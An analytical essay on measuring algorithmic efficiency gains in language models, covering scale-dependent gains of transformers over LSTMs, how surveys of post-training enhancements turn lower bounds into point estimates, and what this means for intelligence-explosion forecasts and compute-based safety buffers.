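Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated for roughly the decade to 2023. They began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, reverting one component at a time to an older version. They then compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach:

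| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each attention step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an older optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary embeddings instead of the original position encoding | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (the formula that transforms each unit's output) | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for the learning rate | less than 1.05 |

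The changes and the switch from an LSTM, a recurrent network that was standard before the transformer, together gave a gain of 7.9. Multiplying this by published values for mixture of experts, data and tokenizers brought the total to only 75.8, so experiments at this scale explain very little of the 22,000.

The combined gain was also smaller than the product of the separate gains. To measure it, Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer with four components reverted at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was 1.33 times as efficient. Relative to the LSTM, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

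These two comparisons show almost the same shortfall, with each prediction about 2.7 times too high. The 21.7 figure includes a measured gain for moving from the LSTM to the Retro transformer, so the error in both cases comes from the four later changes.

The shortfall also depends on how one measures the combined gain. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many models, while the separate gains come from individual training runs. Individual runs give a combined gain of 2.7, which makes the prediction only about 1.3 times too high. In Sanderson and colleagues' results, the combined gain is even closer to the product of the separate gains. Their three separate gains multiply to 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger, compared with measured totals of 3.48 and 1.80.

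Gundlach and colleagues suggest that components work best with others from the same period. If so, reverting a single component causes a loss larger than that component's share of the total gain. Published ablations usually revert one component at a time, so multiplying their results probably overstates the total gain, though these experiments give different estimates of how much.

### From one number to a function of compute

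The ablations left a gap of at least 290-fold, so Gundlach and colleagues tested whether gains grow with scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. From each loss they subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no amount of training can remove. They then fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute C:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

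| Model | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

A larger α means that loss falls faster as compute grows. To find the gain, suppose an LSTM trained with compute C performs as well as a transformer trained with C/f(C). Setting their two power laws equal and solving for f gives:

f(C) = (A_L/A_T)^(1/α_T) × C^(1 − α_L/α_T)

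L stands for the LSTM and T for the modern transformer. If both had the same α, the exponent of C would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale. With the measured values, the exponent is about 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles whenever the LSTM's compute grows tenfold.

The transformer's gain is 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at the better loss of 4.4. Extending the curves to the compute developers used in 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77. A researcher who tested only the smallest models would have underestimated the gain at that scale by a factor of about ten. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol, which also found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs.

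Most of the other changes didn't show this effect. SGD and AdamW had nearly parallel curves, as did the Retro and modern transformers, so Gundlach and colleagues treat those gains as constant. But the Retro and modern exponents differ by 0.004. If that difference is real, the gain from the four later changes would nearly double between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP.

### How 77 compares with earlier estimates

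Gundlach and colleagues describe their figure of 77 as slightly higher than earlier ones, citing gains of 60 from Ho and colleagues and 20 to 50 from Sanderson and colleagues. But Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 7.2 for the transformer, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7, so the cited 60 is above their range.

The figure of 60 probably comes from an example in the same paper. Ho and colleagues cite Hernandez and Brown's finding that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute. That comparison covers one translation test and includes any other improvements made in the three years between the models.

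The two earlier figures close to 77 both come from translation results, while the pooled regression gives a gain about ten times lower. One likely reason is that the regression uses the same scaling exponents for transformers and older designs, so it can lower a transformer's predicted loss by a constant percentage but can't make that loss fall faster with compute. The term for the model's date may also account for some of the transformer's benefit. The new experiments contradict the regression's estimate for the transformer, although their results are closer to its total for the whole period.

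The new estimate may be too low because Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of 128 tokens. Ho and colleagues note that the transformer's advantage may be larger on texts of more than 1,000 tokens.

### The choice of reference model

If gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older model is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that share the same design but use more compute every year. The transformers' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

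The advantage over LSTMs grows during this series without any new inventions, only because each new model is larger and the two scaling curves diverge. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so researchers running a regression on release dates could mistake this widening advantage for a steady flow of new ideas.

This also limits what we can infer about the future from a historical rate. If developers stopped improving their methods today, their models would still appear to make rapid algorithmic progress relative to a 2012 LSTM as long as compute kept growing. A reported rate is therefore hard to interpret without the reference model and the amount of compute.

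### Extending small runs to 2023

The experiments alone can't explain the 22,000-fold estimate, because that figure refers to much larger models. Gundlach and colleagues therefore extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for compute in 2023, and divided the total gain into three parts:

- 352 from replacing LSTMs with transformers that followed the 2020 scaling rule, which put most extra compute into model size;
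- 3.7 from switching to the Chinchilla rule;
- 2.6 from changes with a constant gain, including a published value of 2 for mixture of experts.

The total gain is about 3,360, or a factor of 2.1 a year. This is 6.5 times lower than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, better tokenizers and many small innovations could explain the difference, as could errors in the exponents. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate a gain of only about 20 over the same period.

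Gundlach and colleagues calculated the factor of 3.7 from the original Chinchilla formula, not from training runs. They assumed that developers had followed the 2020 rule, although for many models nobody knows which rule was used. Using the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues' reanalysis lowers the factor to about 2.4. The transformer's share of 352 has already been divided by this factor, so it would rise to about 550 and the total wouldn't change.

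Together, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for a gain of 1,309. The fitted curves give roughly this figure only if 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is the transformer's compute, in which case an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it. If 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is the LSTM's compute, as in the study's formal definition of f(C), the same curves give about 230. The first figure measures the extra compute the LSTM would need, while the second measures the compute saved by using the transformer. The gap between them becomes large when the gain changes with scale.

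The LSTM's curve has to be extrapolated much further than the transformer's. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. Estimating the compute an LSTM would need to match the 2023 transformer means extrapolating the curve by a factor of more than 100 million.

#### A 25% change in the exponent gap

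Over such a distance, a small change in slope makes a large difference. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25% in either direction and recalculated the total in two ways:

| What stays fixed | Range for the total gain |
|---|---|
| Measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 485 to 35,860 |
| Coefficient A in the power law | 17 to 2.16 million |

They prefer the first method, which keeps the curve on the data at 10¹⁶ FLOP and changes only its slope beyond that point. If A is fixed instead, changing the exponent also shifts the curve in the measured range, so much of the wider range of estimates comes from curves that no longer fit the experiments. But even the narrower range spans a factor of 74 and includes the original estimate of 22,000.

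The fits appear far more certain than this. The 95% intervals for the exponents are at most ±0.001, while 25% of the gap is about 0.0065. Those intervals are valid only if the power law continues unchanged and the training runs represent each design at its best. Gundlach and colleagues expect most of the uncertainty to come from tuning, the data and the value chosen for the irreducible loss, though that value affected the total much less than the exponents did.

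The 25% shows what would happen if the gap were wrong by that much. It isn't a confidence interval, because it doesn't establish how likely such an error is. New training runs have removed the differences between laboratories here, but the headline total of 3,360 still depends on extrapolation, so it is much less well supported than the measured gains of 7.9 and 29.

### Whether the LSTM had a fair chance

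Weak baselines can still be a problem in new experiments, because researchers have to choose how to train the older model. Gundlach and colleagues searched for a learning rate separately for each design. They tried eight rates at each of 11 sizes, with 5% of the recommended training data, and used the results to set the rate for the full runs. For most other settings, they relied on earlier papers or standard practice.

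One of those settings, dropout, made a large difference. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and earlier work recommended it for LSTMs. A small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. On the fitted LSTM curve, that improvement corresponds to roughly eight times as much compute, about the same as the entire gain of 7.9 at small scale. The conversion is rough because such high losses lie outside the range of the fit. Gundlach and colleagues noticed the problem and trained without dropout, but other settings could matter as much.

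They also tried adding a second layer to the LSTM, which made the results worse at every size. Their transformer exponent of 0.093 is within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 found by another study that used the same tokenizer and similar data. The LSTM exponent has no similar check because they found very little research on scaling LSTMs, yet the transformer's estimated gain depends heavily on that exponent.

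Better tuning can change how two optimizers compare. Researchers long considered SGD much worse than Adam for training transformers, until a 2025 study found that the difference could be very small with the right settings. Gundlach and colleagues used settings recommended in that study and still measured a gain of 1.67 for AdamW. They also found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD in batches of more than 128 passages.

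The researchers acknowledge that undiscovered "golden" settings could shrink the gains or change how they scale. Finding the best way to scale transformers took the field years, and few people have reason to put as much effort into LSTMs. An old baseline can therefore remain under-tuned even when researchers seriously try to treat it fairly.

### How often developers measure gains

Scale dependence matters in a debate about whether AI systems could speed up their own development by discovering better algorithms, without more chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. Many models of it depend on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If r is high enough, each round of improvements makes the next one come faster.

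Epoch AI argues that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from applying a few scale-dependent changes at larger scales. If so, past efficiency growth overstates what researchers could achieve with a fixed amount of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the effect could support an argument for or against an intelligence explosion, depending on other assumptions.

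Davidson (2026), the survey's first author, addresses the objection in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* and concludes that the bias is real but probably small. Its size depends on how much compute grows between an algorithm's discovery and the measurement of its gain. In Davidson's hypothetical example, mixture of experts gives a gain of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵. A developer who measures the gain only after compute has grown that much will record a gain of 4, most of which comes from scaling.

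A second invented example shows how a developer might measure a year's progress. The developer trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and its next one, using better algorithms, with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. There are two ways to calculate the gain:

1. Compare the 2026 model with the scaling curve for the 2025 algorithms. If the old algorithms would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, the gain is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.3.
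2. Train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5.

Davidson guesses that reported gains come from the first method. The second suits the question about an intelligence explosion better, because compute would stay roughly constant during one. The difference is modest in this example, and it should be smaller still if developers measure every few months, as Davidson guesses they do.

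The transformer's measured scaling allows a rough check. At 4.1-fold growth a year, compute grows about 1.4-fold in three months. On the fitted curves, that raises the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM by about 15%, compared with about 70% after a full year. Frequent measurement would therefore remove most of the bias from one discovery as scale-dependent as the transformer, but several such discoveries in quick succession would each add some bias.

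Frequent measurement also changes what counts as progress. Once both the old and the new algorithms include mixture of experts, the comparison excludes any further growth in its advantage. This exclusion is appropriate when forecasting progress with fixed compute, but it would be misleading in a history of efficiency since 2012, because the growing advantage did reduce the compute developers needed.

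Outsiders can only guess how companies calculate their gains, so Davidson asks them to publish the data. The second calculation requires the old algorithms' scaling curve and the new algorithms' performance at the old level of compute. In the Forethought podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and James Tillman discuss why data that could settle these questions remains inside AI companies.

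*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* shows how much such data could matter. A software intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of its simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether one occurs, more than all the other inputs combined.

In November 2026, OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on text from the company's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The figures don't provide what Davidson asks for, because a trend over time can't show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from more compute. To separate the two, OpenAI would have to train a model with its 2026 algorithms and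 its 2025 compute, and publish the result beside the 2025 scaling curve.

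## How bounds become single numbers when they are summarised and reused

Anyone who needs a figure for the compute-equivalent gain from prompting, tools or fine-tuning still has to take it from published lists, which mix lower bounds with point estimates. "More than 26" and "about 8" look alike in a table, and people can easily lose the difference when they average, multiply or cite the numbers.

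### What a mixed list can support

Nine of the thirteen gains in Davidson and colleagues' summary table are lower bounds: 9, 10, 13, 20, 22, 26, 26, 43 and 3,900. The other four are point estimates: 5, 6, 8 and 10. These totals again count fine-tuning on cleaned data once.

The median of a list of lower bounds is a lower bound on the median gain, because at least half of the techniques have bounds at or above that median and each technique's gain is at least as high as its bound. The median in the survey's list is 13. All four point estimates in the list are below 13, so the median gain is at least 13 however wrong they are.

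The median depends on the middle entry, WebGPT's bound of 13, which is doubtful. It comes from a chart in which using eight times as much fine-tuning data improved the answers more than scaling the model from 13 to 175 billion parameters did. The bound therefore measures the value of extra demonstrations of web browsing, not the value of browsing over not browsing. Without it, the median falls to 10.

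Lower bounds can also be summarised by counting how many exceed a threshold. Nine of the thirteen techniques have lower bounds above 5, so the survey's headline that most exceed 5 holds without the point estimates. At least six exceed 20, described as "some" in the survey's abstract and "many" in its executive summary. The other seven are not necessarily below 20, since a technique listed as "more than 9" could have a gain of 50. The counts hold only if the individual bounds are true, and those bounds mostly describe each technique's best test. An accurate headline would be that most of the techniques exceed 5 on at least one benchmark.

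The mean of this list is 315, or about 17 without InstructGPT. The list mixes point estimates, which may be too high, with lower bounds, which the true gains may exceed by an unknown amount, so the mean is neither a lower bound nor an estimate of the average gain. A range of "5 to 3,900" has the same problem, because 3,900 is itself a lower bound and the true gain could be higher.

### Figures that change within the survey

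Several gains appear in different forms in different parts of the survey:

| Technique | In the text | In the summary table |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | about 13 | more than 13 |
| AlphaCode's six techniques | more than 6 | about 6 |
| Step-by-step prompting on GSM8K | about 9 | more than 9 |
| Minerva with voting, two easier tests | 6 and 12, later 30 | more than 6 |
| Minerva with voting, two harder tests | 2,400 and 1,200,000, later 2,400 | more than 2,000 |
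| InstructGPT, human preference | more than 3,900, 520 in a footnote, later 3,900 | more than 3,900 |

#### Minerva's "more than 2,000"

The figure of 2,000 comes from the fitted straight lines, which gave estimates of 2,400 on one test and 1.2 million on the other. It can't be a bound from comparing a Minerva model with a PaLM model, because the highest possible bound is about 63, or 67 with rounded sizes. "More than" here means that both estimates are above 2,000, but readers will take the figure for a bound like the others in the column.

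The table's "more than 6" for the two easier tests also comes from the fits, and here it is lower than the bound the scores support. Lewkowycz and colleagues report that the 62-billion-parameter Minerva with voting beat the largest PaLM on both tests, scoring 68.5% on GSM8K and 63.5% on MMLU-STEM. The gain at that size is therefore more than 8.6. The figure of 30 in the survey's discussion matches neither the fits nor the pairs.

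#### InstructGPT's 3,900

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on answers written by people, then using reinforcement learning to favor the kinds of answers that human judges preferred. The survey's figure of 3,900 is the product of two bounds, 30 for the first stage and 130 for the second, both read from a chart of how often judges preferred each model.

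Ouyang and colleagues trained models of only three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, so the possible ratios are about 4.6, 29 and 135. The 30 must come from comparing the two larger sizes. The 520 in the footnote is 4 times 130, and the 4 is presumably the ratio between the two smaller sizes.

Multiplying the bounds takes two steps:

1. The 1.3-billion-parameter model with both stages does better than the 175-billion model with the first stage alone, which gives the factor of 130.
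2. The 175-billion model with the first stage does better than a plain model 30 times larger, which would have about 5 trillion parameters.

Nobody tested the second step. The factor of 30 is for a fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters, and the chain is valid only if it also holds at 175 billion, where there was no larger baseline for comparison. The figure of 520 depends on a similar assumption about a plain model with 700 billion parameters. Davidson and colleagues also equate a good prompt with a more than 130-fold increase in model size, so including that stage in the multiplication would give a gain of over 500,000.

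Judges preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had solved examples in its prompt. This direct comparison supports a lower bound of 135, but Ouyang and colleagues claim only that their method improved helpfulness "more so than a 100x model size increase".

The survey's separate bound of 130 for InstructGPT on other benchmarks may also be invalid. Davidson and colleagues report that the smallest InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3 on one of those benchmarks, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. But Ouyang and colleagues found that their main version of the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. If both statements refer to that version, the largest GPT-3 must score lower than this smaller one. The pairwise rule assumes that the baseline improves with compute, so the bound would be invalid, and the gain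 at the smaller size would be below 1.

#### Comparing bounds with each other

Davidson and colleagues suggest, with little confidence, that combining techniques brings large benefits, because their highest gains come from combinations. Much of this pattern is explained by the sizes of the models tested. WebGPT combined with a method for choosing among several answers has a bound of 220 because the smallest model tested had 760 million parameters. Verification has a bound of 26 because its smallest model had 6 billion. Both bounds are the highest that the tested models allowed, so we can't tell which gain is larger.

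### Lost bounds and ranges in later papers

Gundlach and colleagues put the efficiency gain from better training data at no more than 3 and call it highly uncertain. Later in the paper, they treat it as "about 3" when they multiply gains to get their small-scale total of 75.8. Because one factor is an upper bound, the total is also an upper bound, even if the other factors are exactly right. If better data contributed nothing, the total would be about 25.

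The substitution doesn't harm the argument that small-scale gains explain little of the 22,000-fold improvement, because a figure that may be too high is the cautious choice there. But citing 75.8 as an estimate of small-scale progress would be a mistake. The limit of 3 isn't strict, because it holds for most but not all of the older web datasets in one comparison. The multiplication also doesn't account for the paper's finding that combined gains fell short of their product.

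Gundlach and colleagues also cite the gain from reasoning models as equivalent to 10 times the pretraining compute. They keep Epoch AI's central estimate and the warning about higher running costs, but leave out the range of 1 to 100 and the limitation to a few mathematics and science tests. Their results don't depend on this figure, but a reader who takes it from their paper won't know that it could be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction.

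### Adding up the gains

The most ambitious reuse of the survey is *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written for SaferAI's risk assessments. In it, Lifland, Becker and Campos forecast how much more capable an openly released or stolen model would become as people applied new techniques to it. They say their forecast contains a lot of guesswork, and they published it to get feedback.

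They began by turning each technique's results into one number for an "average task":

| Technique | Published gains they cite | Value for an average task |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | more than 15 and more than 220 | 8 |
| Few-shot prompting | more than 26 on SuperGLUE, 1 to 2 on several tests | 26 |
| Step-by-step prompting | more than 9 on many tests, about 1.5 on others | 3 |
| Verification | more than 26 | 20 |
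| InstructGPT | more than 3,900, more than 130, none on many tests | 30 |

Lowering the values makes sense, because a bound from a technique's best test isn't a bound for an average task. But the lowered values are no longer bounds, and their error is unknown. The method is also rough. Lifland and colleagues divided tasks into five main groups and counted a technique that helps with only one group at a fifth of its gain. A technique with a gain of 4 on coding and no effect elsewhere would get a value of 0.8, which would wrongly imply that it makes models worse.

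Lifland and colleagues then combined techniques of the same type by multiplying the larger gain by the smaller one raised to a "composability" exponent, which they chose by judgment. An exponent of 1 means the gains multiply fully, and 0 means the weaker technique adds nothing. For example, WebGPT had a gain of 8 and retrieval had a gain of 2. They gave retrieval an exponent of 0.2 because it resembles WebGPT, so the combined gain is 8 × 2^0.2, or about 9.

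Finally, they combined the five types, sorted from the largest gain, C₀, to the smallest, C₄:

total = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

Lifland and colleagues set M to 0.6. For October 2023, their table gives gains of 169 for data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into a total of about 45,000. The total is about 1,200 with M at 0.3 and 2.4 million with M at 0.8, and they call both values of M defensible. Their fitted growth rate is tenfold a year with M at 0.6, and between 4-fold and 40-fold across the range they consider.

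One input looks like a leftover from an earlier draft. The running total for data techniques starts at 30, for InstructGPT. The next technique has an exponent of 0, so the total should stay at 30, but it jumps to 134. That is almost exactly 175 divided by 1.3, the bound for InstructGPT from comparing the largest and smallest models. Lifland and colleagues seem to have reduced the bound to 30 in one column but not the other. Correcting this lowers the October 2023 total from about 45,000 to about 19,000.

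The total also includes techniques that exceed the forecast's own compute limit. Lifland and colleagues set out to count only techniques that multiply the compute per question by 100 or less, but their table lists multipliers of 200 for verification and about 160 for LATS.

#### Evidence on how gains combine

Lifland and colleagues had one measured result to guide the exponents. On HotpotQA, they estimated a gain of 4 for ReAct, 400 for LATS and about 1,850 for both together, slightly more than the 1,600 that comes from multiplying the separate gains. But the combined figure seems to come from the version of LATS that scored 71%, which adds a first attempt from memory to an agent that already uses ReAct. If so, the combined figure doesn't measure what ReAct adds to LATS.

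The Minerva paper contains a cleaner comparison. On GSM8K, the largest PaLM model scored 56.5% alone, 58.8% with Minerva's fine-tuning, 74.4% with voting and 78.5% with both. The separate improvements of 2.3 and 17.9 points add up to 20.2, slightly less than the measured improvement of 22.0. On a straight-line scaling curve, adding points is the same as multiplying compute-equivalent gains, so the two techniques appear to combine fully. This suggests an exponent near 1 for this pair, well above 0.6, but the comparison covers only one test and one model size.

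Lifland and colleagues mainly conclude that the data are insufficient and that experiments should measure combinations directly. They also suggest that gains may have a ceiling. They consider it practically impossible for any enhancement to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would cap the gain there below 10,000. Their total for an average task exceeds 10,000, with or without the correction.

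### Safety margins need an upper limit

Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, in which developers restrict a model before it reaches a dangerous level of capability, because later techniques might raise it to that level. If models without enhancements become dangerous at a training compute of D, and enhancements could provide a compute-equivalent gain of at most G, developers would need to apply the restrictions at D/G.

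A lower bound can't be used as the value of G, because it proves that a smaller margin would be inadequate but not that a margin of that size is enough. If D is 10²⁶ FLOP and the gain is known only to be more than 26, restrictions must start no later than about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But if the true gain is 260, a model just under that limit could perform like a plain model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the dangerous level.

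A few of the published results are upper bounds, such as a compute-equivalent gain of less than 9 for Minerva's fine-tuning on two tests. Each applies to one technique, one test and one model size. None covers combinations of techniques or techniques not yet invented, and a safety margin has to cover both.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on using compute limits in regulation, cites the survey for the proposal that regulators add a safety buffer measured in equivalent pre-training compute, which the survey supports. It also cites the survey for the claim that enhancements are unlikely to let models match others pre-trained with "orders of magnitude more compute", but the survey doesn't establish such a limit. The survey reports gains of one or two orders of magnitude on particular benchmarks and lists the question of a ceiling as future work. The claim may still be true of general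 capability, since many enhancements help only in a narrow area, but it needs different evidence.

A margin in units of compute doesn't work for tasks that no bare model can do, because the gain is undefined. Developers can instead set the margin in terms of test results. In Anthropic's 2023 policy, which Davidson and colleagues cite as an example, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. Setting such a margin still requires judging how much enhancements could raise the success rate.

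Retesting allows a smaller margin, because the margin then has to cover only the improvement expected before the next test. Developers who monitor how customers use a model can also withdraw access if someone finds a dangerous enhancement. Neither option exists once a model's parameters are public or stolen. Under the range of growth rates given by Lifland and colleagues, the margin for such a model would have to be about 16-fold to 1,600-fold to cover just the first two years.

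### A format that keeps the differences visible

Most of these errors would be harder to make if authors reported bounds and estimates in separate columns, next to the test and the size of the enhanced model. The table below does this for five results. Its last column gives the highest bound that the tested models could have produced, which is the largest baseline's compute divided by the enhanced model's.

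| Technique and test | Enhanced model | Lower bound | Upper bound | Estimate | Highest possible bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, GSM8K | 6B | 26 | none | none | 26 |
| Process supervision, MATH | small model | 1 | 200 | 8 (between baselines) | 200 |
| Minerva with voting, MATH | 8B | 63 | none | 630 to 830,000 (beyond baselines) | 63 |
| Minerva with voting, GSM8K | 62B | 8.6 | none | 21 (beyond baselines) | 8.6 |
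| InstructGPT, human preference | 1.3B | 135 | none | none | 135 |

In four of these rows the lower bound equals the highest possible bound, so only a larger baseline could narrow the result. People copying the table should leave an empty estimate column empty. Anyone who multiplies the gains from two rows should state the model size at which each was measured. Doing so would have immediately revealed the problem with the 3,900 figure.
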